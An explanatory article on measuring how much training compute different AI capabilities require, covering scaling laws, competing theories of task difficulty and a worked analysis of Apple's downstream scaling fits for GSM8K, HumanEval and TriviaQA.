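# Measuring how much compute a capability requires across task types

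## What it means for a capability to need more compute

AI models improve when developers train them with more computing power, or compute, but they improve faster at some tasks than at others. For instance, chatbots that speak fluent English came before autonomous robots. Some forecasters conclude that the capabilities still missing improve less per unit of compute than those already achieved, and that progress will slow as developers reach these harder capabilities.

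Ege Erdil, formerly of the research institute Epoch AI, has argued along these lines twice. In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, Erdil (2024) expects perception and bodily skill to take longer to automate than abstract reasoning, because evolution had far more time to refine the brain's methods for seeing and moving. He calls this view speculative. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) adds that machines lose their advantage as they take on more of what people do. He puts computers at billions of times human speed in arithmetic, a thousand times in translation, and less than ten times in agentic work, where a system plans and carries out many steps on its own. The earlier essay concerns the order in which tasks are automated, and the later one mostly concerns the compute needed to run a trained system, so neither gives a figure for how much training a missing capability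 would take.

*Fact checking Moravec's paradox* argues that the pattern is only a selection effect. Researchers discuss tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines, or the reverse, and ignore the thousands that are easy for both or hard for both. On this view, nobody has yet tested the claim on a fair sample of tasks.

Assumptions about how much more compute a capability needs change forecasts by years. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) guessed that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would take about 10,000 times the effective compute (training compute multiplied by gains in efficiency) of AI able to do a fifth of them, and he considered anything from ten to a hundred million times plausible. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo's modelled date for the full automation of coding moves five years later, to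 2034, if he drops the assumption that each doubling in the length of task an AI can manage is easier than the last.

### Training compute and the law for loss

A language model is a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Training adjusts them so that the model gets better at predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a text. Training compute is all the arithmetic this takes, counted in FLOPs, where one FLOP is one operation on decimal numbers. For pre-training, the long first stage in which the model learns to predict text, a short formula gives a good estimate:

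$$C \approx 6ND$$

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) explains the factor of six. When the model processes one token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so the forward pass takes about 2N operations. The backward pass, which computes how to change each parameter, takes about twice as many, or 4N. The total is about 6N operations per token, or 6ND for all D tokens.

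*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), for example, reports that Meta's largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, which matches the figure Meta reports. The formula omits the computation that grows with the length of text the model processes at once. Kaplan and colleagues' fuller expression includes it, but this adds only about 4 per cent for this model, which processed 8,000 tokens at a time in its main training stage.

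What does the compute buy? The most regular answer concerns pre-training loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token of text it has not seen. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls as a power of compute, provided that the developer has enough data and picks the best model size for the budget:

$$L \propto C^{-0.050}$$

With that exponent, ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11 per cent, and another tenfold increase cuts what remains by the same proportion. Halving the loss would take about a million times the compute. So even if the same smooth law holds throughout, each further tenfold step takes more FLOPs than all the steps before it combined. A forecaster who says that the missing capabilities are "harder per unit of compute" must therefore mean something stronger, that they need more tenfold increases in compute or gain less from each one.

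The law cannot run on for ever, since some of what comes next in a text is unpredictable even in principle. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, built that limit into their version:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

E is the loss of a perfect predictor. The term with N is the penalty for limited model size, and the term with D is the penalty for limited training. Using this fit and two other methods on more than 400 training runs, the team concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion as the compute budget grows. Kaplan's team had recommended putting most of any increase into model size. With ten times the compute, they would have made the model 5.5 times larger and used only 1.8 times as many tokens.

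Hoffmann and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to the learning rate, the size of the adjustments made during training, which should shrink towards the end of a run. Kaplan's team had used one schedule for runs of every length, so losses measured partway through a long run were worse than a run planned to stop at that point would have achieved. This made shorter runs look less effective than they are, which contributed to the conclusion that model size should grow faster than the amount of data. To test their own answer, Hoffmann's team trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute budget as the earlier Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.5 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge across many subjects, more than 7 points above Gopher. A later replication, *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), disputes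 the error ranges Hoffmann's team reported for its fit.

Two models trained with the same amount of compute can differ a good deal in what they can do. The usual rule of thumb is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter, but according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), that ratio is best only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. Developers now often train small models on far more tokens because small models cost less to run. Meta trained its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter. A model trained this way uses more compute than it needs to reach its loss, so estimates of a task's compute needs based on it will be too high.

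### Why a law for loss is not a law for tasks

Loss is an average over every token in a body of text, and most of those tokens have nothing to do with any particular task. A model can lower its loss by getting better at predicting spelling, names or the stock phrases in legal notices without getting any better at writing correct proofs. Researchers use the term "downstream task" for a test of something a model can do other than predict text. Showing that a model with lower loss also does better on downstream tasks requires separate evidence.

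A model's benchmark score can sometimes be forecast well from smaller training runs. Meta's Llama team forecast its largest model's score on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, in two stages. Using runs of up to 10²² FLOPs, it first fitted a line relating training compute to the probability that small models gave the correct answers. It then fitted an S-shaped curve relating that probability to the share of questions answered correctly, adding older, larger Llama 2 models to cover the upper part of the curve. The forecast extrapolated over nearly four orders of magnitude (factors of ten) in compute and was only slightly too low.

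In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed existing data on many tasks and found a close fit to a simple linear law in 39 per cent of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the experimental setting could completely alter the trend. Capabilities are easier to predict when the training data stays the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues in which models trained on the same data to equal pre-training loss had matching capabilities, whatever their size or architecture.

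If that holds, models begin to pass each task at some level of loss, and small differences in that level mean large differences in compute. With Kaplan and colleagues' exponent, a task that needs a 10 per cent lower loss than another needs about eight times the compute.

### Three meanings of "harder"

On a plot of a task's score against training compute, where each step along the horizontal axis is a tenfold increase, "harder" could refer to three different features of the curve.

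Needing more compute could mean having a higher threshold compute, meaning that the model needs more training before it reaches a stated score. Davidson's factor of 10,000 is a comparison of thresholds. It could also mean having a shallower scaling slope, so that each tenfold increase in compute adds less to the score. Kokotajlo's five years depend on the slope, as does *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), which derives future task lengths from the growth of compute. Or it could mean having a lower ceiling, a score that more compute of the same kind does not raise. A ceiling may come from the models, for example when the training text lacks information the task requires, or from a test with errors in its answer key.

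These readings can conflict for the same pair of tasks. In an invented example, models score 30 per cent on task A at 10²² FLOPs, gain 10 points with each tenfold increase in compute, and never pass 75. On task B, they score zero until 10²³ FLOPs, then gain 25 points with each tenfold increase, up to a ceiling of 95.

| Training compute (FLOPs) | Score on task A | Score on task B |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 30% | 0% |
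| 10²³ | 40% | 0% |
| 10²⁴ | 50% | 25% |
| 10²⁵ | 60% | 50% |
| 10²⁶ | 70% | 75% |
| 10²⁷ | 75% | 95% |

Which task is harder depends on the measure. At a pass mark of 50 per cent, task B is harder because it needs ten times as much compute as task A. Judged by slope or by ceiling, task A is harder. The threshold result also depends on the pass mark. The curves cross at about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, where both scores are near 67 per cent, and for any higher pass mark task A needs more compute than task B. At a pass mark of 80 per cent, no amount of compute is enough for task A.

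A forecaster looking at models trained with 10²⁴ FLOPs would probably call task B the hard one and expect it to stay hard, and would be proved wrong before compute increased a hundredfold. Real curves are less regular than these. Nearly all of them flatten near zero and near their ceiling, so the slope also depends on which part of the curve someone measures.

### What has to stay fixed

A threshold in FLOPs means little unless whoever reports it also states the split between parameters and tokens and six other conditions.

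- The score level. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of task that a system completes at a given rate of success. The talk *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling* points out a puzzle in its data: the trend for 80 per cent success has basically the same slope over time as the trend for 50 per cent, although reliable success seems much the harder demand. Raising the bar there shortens the tasks a given system can manage and leaves the rate of progress about where it was.
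- The metric. A test that gives marks only for a fully correct answer and a test that gives marks for each correct step can put the same model on opposite sides of a pass mark. They can also give it different slopes.
- The training data. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) notes that models trained with the same compute on different data perform differently on downstream tasks. Meta's team gave a sharp example when it mixed the training problems of GSM8K, a set of school maths questions, into the last phase of pre-training. The 8-billion-parameter model improved by 24 per cent on the held-out questions, while the 405-billion-parameter model, with some fifty times the compute, hardly gained at all. A little of the right data did for the small model part of what scale had done for the large one.
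- Post-training, the later stages that shape how a model answers. Meta reports strong gains in coding and reasoning from this stage, and the 6ND estimate for pre-training leaves its cost out.
- Prompting and tools. On MMLU the smallest Llama 3 model scored 69.4 per cent when the prompt gave it five worked examples and 73.0 when it had no examples but reasoned step by step. For the largest model the scores were 87.3 and 88.6. The change of prompt lifted both models and also flattened the slope between them, from 17.9 points to 15.6. A calculator would do more than either prompt on a test of long multiplication.
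- Inference compute, the arithmetic a model uses while answering. A forward pass costs about 2N operations per token, so the largest Llama 3 spends roughly 8 × 10¹¹ FLOPs on each token it writes, and at least ten times as much on an answer ten times as long. Erdil observes that recent reasoning models write many tokens of working for each token of their final answer. A model may pass a test with that allowance and fail without it, on identical training.

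### Needing more compute and arriving later

One capability *needs more compute* than another if its threshold compute is higher when these conditions are the same for both. A capability *arrived later* if the first released system to pass the chosen score came out on a later date. People easily infer the first from the second because the largest training runs have grown year after year. A capability that arrives late therefore tends to appear in a model trained with a lot of compute, whether or not it needed that much. It may have arrived late because developers had only just collected the right data or had not tried before.

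Computer vision shows how hard it can be to separate a lack of compute from other causes of delay. Erdil notes that computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s, but that programs matched people at marking out the objects in a photograph only in the 2010s. According to *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, researchers had most of the scientific ideas behind deep learning by the 1980s, but the breakthrough in recognising objects came only around 2012 because it required graphics chips, which the field had only recently thought of using. Part of the delay arose because earlier machines couldn't do enough arithmetic, and part because nobody had tried hardware that was already on sale, but the date of the breakthrough doesn't show how many years were due to each.

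## Theories of why tasks would differ in compute

A theory of how models learn might show how much compute a capability needs, which the date the capability first appeared cannot. One task could need more training than another because the skills it uses are rare in the training data, because it combines many skills, or because feedback on it comes late. The human version of the skill may also have evolved over a longer time, or the task may depend on a large stock of facts. Each explanation ranks tasks differently, and researchers have proved a minimum requirement only for stored facts.

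### Rare skills

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) suppose that models learn in separate pieces called quanta, such as a fact or the ability to continue a sequence of numbers. A model either has a quantum or lacks it, and it learns the most useful ones first, meaning those that most often help it predict the training text.

The team also assumes that these frequencies follow a power law. Number the quanta from the most used to the least used, and the k-th one helps with a share of predictions given by

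$$p_k = \frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)}$$

where α is a positive constant and ζ(α+1) is the number that makes all the shares add up to one. Suppose that each prediction depends on a single quantum, and that learning it cuts the loss on those predictions from b to a. A model that has learned the first n quanta still has the higher loss on everything that depends on the others, so its average loss is

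$$L_n = a + (b-a)\sum_{k=n+1}^{\infty} p_k \approx a + \frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\,n^{-\alpha}$$

If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to model size N, and the amount by which loss exceeds a falls as N to the power −α. This gives a smooth curve like the one Kaplan's team measured, even though the model gains each skill in a single jump.

If a model needs at least τ examples to learn a quantum, it learns the k-th one only when the number of training samples reaches τ/p_k. A skill that is ten times rarer therefore needs ten times the data. It also comes later in the order, so the model must be large enough to hold all the quanta ahead of it. Michaud and colleagues measured α at about 0.083 on Pythia, a family of openly released language models. At that value, the rarer skill needs a model about 8.4 times larger and, by the 6ND formula, about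 84 times the compute.

This derivation does not depend on how complex a skill is. In a toy experiment, the team trained small networks on 500 subtasks, each of which was to determine whether a particular set of three bits, out of 100, contained an odd number of ones. The subtasks were equally complex, but the most common appeared about 6,000 times as often as the rarest. The networks learned them roughly in order of frequency, so someone who saw only that order might have thought the later subtasks were more complex. Performance on each subtask improved suddenly, while the average loss fell smoothly.

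Developers can also make a skill less rare by adding examples of it to the training data, as Meta did with school maths problems for Llama 3. In the quantization model, this raises p_k, which lowers the threshold compute without making the skill any simpler.

The model also explains why tasks would differ in slope. A task's score rises over a narrow range of scale if the quanta it draws on are close together in the order, and climbs slowly if they are far apart.

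Evidence from real language models is weaker than the toy results. Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well and grouped them by how similarly training on them would change the model's parameters. If the groups correspond to quanta, their sizes should fall with rank as a power law with an exponent of about −1.08. They measured −1.24, with an uncertainty they put at 0.2 or more, so the agreement is loose.

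On most individual tokens, the loss improved at several model sizes instead of dropping once. The team attributes this to most predictions drawing on several quanta, but concedes that gradual learning might be the simpler explanation. It also concedes that some skills may depend on others and that larger networks learn more from the same data, but its equations include neither effect. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model predicts the exponent for parameters accurately but usually underestimates the exponent for training steps. If so, real models learn rare skills with less training than the quantization model implies, and the factor of 84 is too high.

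### Combinations of skills

Many tasks need several skills at once. To work out who "they" are in "The councillors refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", a reader has to resolve a pronoun, follow the word "because" and know something about demonstrations. In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) ask how quickly a model becomes competent at such combinations as it grows.

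They treat each passage of text as requiring k skills, drawn at random from a large set, and imagine testing a model's understanding of it with multiple-choice questions. They assume that the model's errors closely track its excess loss, the part of its loss above E in Hoffmann's formula. They define competence at a skill as the model's success rate on passages that require it, and competence at a pair of skills as its success rate on passages that require both.

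Because each passage draws its skills at random, a model's errors can concentrate on only a limited share of skills. Without this randomness, a low average error would not guarantee competence at most skills, since the errors could all fall on passages that need the same few. Arora and Goyal use random graph theory to calculate the limit. A typical guarantee would be that, for each of at least 80 per cent of skills, the model makes errors on at most 16 per cent of the passages that need that skill.

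The argument extends to combinations of skills by joining passages in pairs. A double passage counts as wrong if the model makes an error in either half, so the error rate at most doubles. Each double passage requires 2k random skills, which form k random pairs. A model with half the excess loss is therefore at least as accurate on double passages as the original model was on single ones, and the guarantee for single skills now holds for pairs. Groups of four require a quarter of the original excess loss, and groups of eight require an eighth.

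Training a model with ten times the parameters on ten times the tokens takes 100 times the compute and, with the exponents that Hoffmann's team fitted, cuts the excess loss roughly in half. The token counts in the table come from Arora and Goyal's example, and the compute is 6ND.

| Skills combined | Excess loss, relative to start | Training tokens | Training compute, relative to start |
|---|---|---|---|
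| 1 | 1 | 10¹⁰ | 1 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 10¹¹ | 100 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 10¹² | 10,000 |
| 8 | 1/8 | 10¹³ | 1,000,000 |

One example assumes 10,000 basic skills, which allow about 10³² sequences of eight. A training set of 10¹³ tokens could include only a tiny fraction of these sequences, so the model must handle most of them without having seen them.

A millionfold increase in compute is large, but each added skill multiplies the compute required by a smaller factor than the last. Going from one skill to two takes 100 times the compute, while going from eight to nine takes about 2.2 times. If the capabilities that AI still lacks are mainly longer combinations of skills it already has, their thresholds are higher but follow the same pattern.

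The argument guarantees only a minimum of progress, so real models may need less compute than the table shows. The guarantee covers only combinations of no more skills than an ordinary passage uses, and only text like the training text. Arora and Goyal cannot predict how fast the loss falls within a particular subject, such as maths, and they leave writing and dialogue to later work. In their theory, as in the quantization model, models learn combinations of common skills sooner than combinations of rare ones.

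### Delayed feedback

Ajeya Cotra's theory is that the compute a task requires depends on how long a model must wait to find out how well it did. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimates the compute needed to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would make the economy grow about ten times faster. Cotra defines "effective horizon length" as roughly the amount of experience needed to tell whether a small change to the model has made it better or worse. It can be as short as one token for predicting text, and could be months or years for an agent that has to manage a long project.

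Her formula for training compute is

$$C = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}$$

F is the number of FLOPs the model uses per subjective second, where subjective time is how long a person would take over the same material. For a language model, a textbook from the French AI safety centre CeSIA equates a subjective second to about three or four words. H is the effective horizon length in subjective seconds, and KP^α is the number of horizons the model must be trained on. P is the number of parameters, and K and α are constants that Cotra estimates from earlier machine learning results. This α is unrelated to the one in the quantization model.

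Cotra estimates the compute needed to train a model that learns new video games as quickly as a person does. She assumes a horizon of one hour, or 3,600 seconds, and a network between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size, with 3 × 10⁹ parameters and 10¹¹ FLOPs per subjective second. With K at 1,700 and α at 0.8, the model must experience about 6.5 × 10¹⁰ horizons, which takes about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOPs. (Her printed calculation has 10¹¹ in place of the parameter count, but her total is consistent with 3 × 10⁹ parameters.) If the same network got useful feedback every second, it would need 3,600 times less compute, or about 6.5 × 10²¹ FLOPs.

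For transformative AI, she uses central values of about 10¹⁶ FLOPs per subjective second and 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. The formula gives about 6 × 10³⁰ FLOPs for a horizon of one second and 2 × 10³⁸ for a horizon of one year. She called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty.

Cotra's case for a long horizon starts from how slowly current methods learn. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, trained on 400,000 subjective years of play, while professional players train for a few years. Cotra thinks transformative AI would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do. She also thinks developers would probably have to train a model to be a good learner, since they are unlikely to design an efficient learning method by hand. Evolution produced good learners by selecting animals over whole generations, which lasted months or years. She treats the length of a generation as a naive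 default for the horizon length, H.

Cotra also gives reasons why the horizon might be much shorter. People can reward steps that usually lead to good results without waiting for the result, and a model can learn short steps of reasoning and chain them together. A task may also need slow feedback for only a small part of it. If 999 parts in 1,000 have a horizon of one step and the remaining part has a horizon of 10,000 steps, the average is only about 11 steps. She points out that OpenAI's program for the video game Dota learned to play well with a horizon of about two minutes, although a game lasts about 20 minutes.

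Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) tested part of this idea in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding the results of its actions. The researchers measured performance by the least compute that any model in a family needed to reach a given reward, which is effectively a threshold compute. In a toy game built on images of handwritten digits, a longer horizon mostly changed the coefficient of the scaling law rather than the exponent. This fits Cotra's formula, where H multiplies total compute without affecting how it grows with model size.

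It is much less certain that one formula would work for every task. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that scaling laws do not exist for arbitrary environments. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* finds that the experimental evidence for the hypothesis is inconclusive and the theoretical evidence weakly supports it. It also makes the practical objection that forecasters have to guess a task's horizon because nobody has a good way to measure it, and this seems to me hard to get around.

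*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review by Astral Codex Ten, reports that by 2022 Cotra had moved her forecast, originally centred on the 2050s, to 2040. The review attributes the error mainly to her estimate of efficiency gains, which was about 30 per cent a year when the real rate was nearer 200 per cent. The horizons mattered little by comparison, because using only the horizon of hours to days barely changes her forecast.

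The review also treats METR's measured time horizons as evidence that Cotra's shortest horizon was wrong. METR measured the length of task that a trained system can complete, whereas H concerns the delay before feedback during training. A model that learned from quick feedback may still complete long tasks, so METR's measurements do not establish the value of H.

### Skills that evolution refined

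In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at checkers far more easily than they could match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. The evolutionary explanation is that natural selection has had far longer to refine seeing and moving than abstract reasoning, which people may do rather badly. To match people at an old skill, a machine must then find a method as good as evolution's, which presumably takes more training.

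Erdil, writing for Epoch AI, thinks this captures something important but calls it inadequate. Basic communication is also an old skill, yet computers exchange information far faster than people can. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) uses the brain's use of resources as one of several grounds for a forecast, along with the availability of training data and the cost of reward signals.

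In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, Arvind Narayanan doubts the evolutionary explanation and warns that the paradox has given people false comfort about how slowly robotics will progress. *Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic* argues more narrowly that human and machine difficulty are not aligned, so the ease of a task for people is very weak evidence of its ease for machines. Erdil agrees that the two are at best weakly correlated, so the dispute is over whether a skill's evolutionary age predicts machine difficulty better.

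The evolutionary argument also depends heavily on the level of performance required. It explains why matching people at an evolutionarily old skill would take a lot of compute, since people set a high standard, but not why a modest level of the skill would. A robot that sorts parcels more slowly than a person may still be worth using, and it could require far less compute than one with human dexterity. No one has turned the argument into a formula that relates years of evolution to FLOPs.

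### Stored facts

It is possible to prove a minimum for factual knowledge. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) invented up to 20 million people and gave each a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. They chose these details at random, so a model could not infer one person's details from another's and had to store them. Choosing at random also let them count the information exactly. A birth date chosen from 67,200 possibilities takes about 16 bits, and all of a person's details except the name take 47.6 bits.

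If a model's parameters contain m bits in total, they can take at most 2ᵐ different settings, so they can distinguish at most 2ᵐ different collections of facts. A model with 8-bit parameters can therefore store at most 8 bits of random facts per parameter.

In practice, models with 1 million to 500 million parameters stored about 2 bits per parameter when training presented each fact 1,000 times, and none exceeded 2.3. This held across several architectures. With only 100 exposures per fact, they stored about 1 bit per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a later estimate of about 3.6 bits per parameter by Morris and colleagues.

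These figures are enough to work out the compute for learning the details of 10 million invented people. Including names, each person takes about 52 bits. If a short biography is about 70 tokens long, the 6ND formula gives:

| Assumption | Parameters | Training tokens | FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 exposures, 2 bits per parameter | 2.6 × 10⁸ | 7 × 10¹¹ | 1.1 × 10²¹ |
| 100 exposures, 1 bit per parameter | 5.2 × 10⁸ | 7 × 10¹⁰ | 2.2 × 10²⁰ |
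| One exposure, 8 bits per parameter (theoretical limit) | 6.5 × 10⁷ | 7 × 10⁸ | 2.7 × 10¹⁷ |

Of the two measured recipes, the one that uses less compute takes about 800 times the proven theoretical minimum. That minimum applies only to models that use all their parameters on every token. Allen-Zhu and Li found that a "mixture of experts" model, which uses 8.8 per cent of its parameters at a time, lost only a factor of 1.3 in capacity. That would cut the compute for a given number of facts by a factor of nearly nine. In all these cases, storing twice as many facts takes about twice the parameters and twice the tokens, and so about four times the compute.

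The rest of the training data also affects how many useful facts a model can store. When seven-eighths of the training tokens were junk, capacity for useful facts seen 100 times fell by a factor of 20. Marking the useful text with a special token limited the drop to a factor of two.

Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a 7-billion-parameter model could hold all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks. The largest Llama 3 model has nearly 60 times as many parameters, so when a model of that size cannot recall a textbook fact, it is more likely that training included the fact too few times than that the model lacked room to store it. Obscure facts could still fill a very large model. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorising all the facts in Wikidata, a public database, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the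 data.

### Where the theories disagree

The theories often rank the same tasks in different orders. The table applies them to four examples. The entries are rough judgements because none of the theories includes a procedure for classifying real tasks.

| Task | Rarity in data | Combination of skills | Delay of feedback | Evolutionary age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling an obscure person's birthday | Late | Early | Early | Early |
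| Answering a question that needs eight common skills | Early | Late | Early | Early |
| Folding laundry as well as a person | Late, for a model trained on text | Uncertain | Early | Late |
| Directing a year-long research project | Late | Late | Late | Early |

The theories differ most on folding laundry. Cotra lists folding among the kinds of repetitive manual work that models could probably learn with short horizons, while the evolutionary argument implies that human dexterity will be among the last abilities AI acquires. The research project is a less useful test because rarity, combination and delayed feedback would explain late mastery equally well.

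Experiments can separate some of these causes by changing one at a time. A developer can repeat a rare fact more often in the training data, or delay the reward in a game without changing its rules, and measure how much the threshold changes. Nobody can vary how long a skill has evolved, so testing that explanation means comparing many evolutionarily old and recent skills at similar pass marks, with similar amounts of training data for each.

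## Controlled training runs and the slopes they give

The most direct way to measure how much training a task takes is to train a series of models that differ only in scale and test each one on the task. The models share an architecture and learn from the same mixture of data, and settings such as the learning rate change with size according to fixed rules. Researchers plot the scores against training compute and fit a curve for each task. From the curve they can read off the task's scaling slope and its threshold compute for any score the models reached. They can do this without knowing why the task is hard, such as whether it requires a rare skill or combines many skills.

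Training dozens of models is expensive, so these experiments use models far smaller than the leading commercial ones. To find out how far a curve can be extended, researchers usually fit it to the smaller runs and compare its predictions for the largest runs with their real scores.

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple (2025) ran 130 experiments of this kind for *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. The largest model had 17.6 billion parameters and was trained on 357 billion tokens. This took 3.8 × 10²² FLOPs, about a thousandth of the compute Meta used for its largest Llama 3 model. Three-quarters of the training text came from filtered web pages, 15 per cent was computer code and 10 per cent was mathematical reasoning. The team tested the models on twelve benchmarks, including multiple-choice tests of science and common sense,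 the factual recall tests TriviaQA and WebQS, the GSM8K school maths questions, and the programming problems in HumanEval and LBPP.

### Predicting scores in two stages or one

Bhagia and colleagues (2024) train a "ladder" of small models and extrapolate the trend to a larger one. As in Meta's forecast for Llama 3, they first predict the probability of the correct answer from compute, then predict the score from that probability. That probability usually rises smoothly even while the share of correct answers stays near chance, so the small models still provide useful information.

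The method suits multiple-choice tests, where each question has a listed answer whose probability a researcher can measure. Many different programs can solve the same coding problem, so it is not obvious which program's probability to use. Errors can also build up from one stage to the next. For example, if a score climbs by 40 points while the loss falls by 0.2, an error of 0.02 in the predicted loss becomes an error of 4 points in the predicted score.

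Krajewski and colleagues propose to skip the middle step and relate the score directly to compute:

$$-\log Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

Q is the share of questions answered correctly, C is training compute, log is the natural logarithm, and A and α are positive constants fitted separately for each task. −log Q is large when Q is close to zero and falls to zero when Q reaches 1. As compute grows, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero and the score rises towards 100 per cent, slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies −log Q by 10 to the power −α, so α measures the slope.

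Multiple-choice tests need an adjustment because a model that has learned nothing still gets some questions right. The team subtracts the score from guessing and rescales the rest:

$$Q' = \frac{Q - Q_{\text{random}}}{1 - Q_{\text{random}}}$$

If guessing scores 25 per cent, for example, a model that scores 62.5 per cent has a Q′ of 0.5.

OpenAI made a similar forecast for GPT-4 in 2023. According to Krajewski and colleagues, OpenAI fitted a power law to smaller models' results on HumanEval and extrapolated from runs that used a thousandth of the compute. It predicted the mean of the logarithms of the pass rates, which gives extra weight to problems that models rarely solve. The Apple team instead takes the logarithm of the overall score. OpenAI also noted that performance on individual problems could get worse with scale even when the average improved smoothly.

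To test their law, Krajewski and colleagues fitted it to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs and predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The predictions were off by 2.0 percentage points on average. The average error was 0.5 points on SciQ, a set of science questions, but 5.6 points on GSM8K. On LBPP it was 1.5 points, which is 13 per cent of the score because all the models scored low.

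A more flexible curve with six constants was off by 2.5 points on average. It and the simple law were each more accurate on six of the twelve benchmarks, so the result is weak evidence that the simple law has the right shape. A factor of 6.7 is also a short extrapolation compared with Meta's or OpenAI's, and a small error at that distance could grow over several more tenfold increases.

The team also compared its direct law with two versions of the two-stage method. The direct law's average error was 1.5 points, against 4.4 and 4.7 for the others. The direct law's averages match those calculated over just five multiple-choice benchmarks in the team's fuller results, so this comparison probably doesn't cover code or maths.

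Krajewski and colleagues blame the build-up of errors, but the second stage can produce errors by itself. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) fitted an S-shaped curve from loss to score for each of 66 tasks. They used each model's true loss, so the first stage contributed no error, but the predicted scores were still off by 3.56 points on average. A small neural network that used losses on individual tokens and the scores from the first fifth of each training run reduced this error to 1.99 points.

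Two-stage prediction can also work well, as Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) showed for MMLU in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*. They fitted the first stage to their own small models, and the second stage also held for models from other developers, including Llama 3. They had first chosen a way of presenting the questions that gave a smooth trend, which may explain some of their success.

### Reading a threshold from a curve

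Rearranging the direct law gives the compute needed for a chosen score:

$$C = \left(\frac{A}{-\log Q}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

Krajewski and colleagues list the fitted constants for every benchmark, but the column headings in their table appear to be wrong. For HumanEval, the table has 0.8393 under A and 8.9600 under alpha. With an exponent of nearly 9, the law would predict a score of almost 100 per cent even for the smallest model.

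The numbers make sense if the column headed A contains e to the power −α and the column headed alpha contains the natural logarithm of A. This mistake would be easy to make. Taking logarithms of both sides of the law gives a straight line with slope −α and intercept log A. Recovering A requires exponentiating the intercept, and exponentiating the slope instead would produce the numbers in the table.

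Another formula in the same work provides a check. The team also fitted scores to the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D, with different constants:

$$-\log Q = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

The constants for this formula are plausible as labelled. The table below uses the corrected reading of the direct law. At 20 tokens per parameter, the second formula gives scores within about one percentage point of the stated scores at all six budgets.

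| Task | α | FLOPs to reach 10% | FLOPs to reach 35% |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (factual recall) | 0.207 | 1.3 × 10²⁰ | 5.8 × 10²¹ |
| HumanEval (code) | 0.175 | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 1.2 × 10²² |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 0.373 | 5.5 × 10²⁰ | 4.5 × 10²¹ |

The calculation of the first threshold for HumanEval uses α = 0.1752 and A = e⁸·⁹⁶, or about 7,785. For a score of 10 per cent, −log Q is 2.303. Dividing 7,785 by 2.303 gives about 3,381, and raising that to the power 1/0.1752 gives 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOPs.

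The ranking of school maths (GSM8K) and code (HumanEval) by compute required reverses as the pass mark rises, as it did for the invented tasks A and B. School maths needs about four times as much compute as code to reach 10 per cent, but code needs nearly three times as much as school maths to reach 35 per cent. The two fitted curves cross at about 1.8 × 10²¹ FLOPs, where both scores are near 23 per cent. At the compute used in the experiment's largest run, the curves give scores of 62 per cent on GSM8K and 42 per cent on HumanEval.

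The reversal is larger than the errors in the team's predictions. Near a score of 35 per cent, an error of 5.6 points on GSM8K corresponds to a factor of about 1.5 in compute, and the average held-out error of 1.7 points on HumanEval corresponds to a factor of about 1.3. Even if both errors went in the same direction, they would not account for the gap at that score. The table also requires no extrapolation, because its constants come from a fit to all the runs, including the largest.

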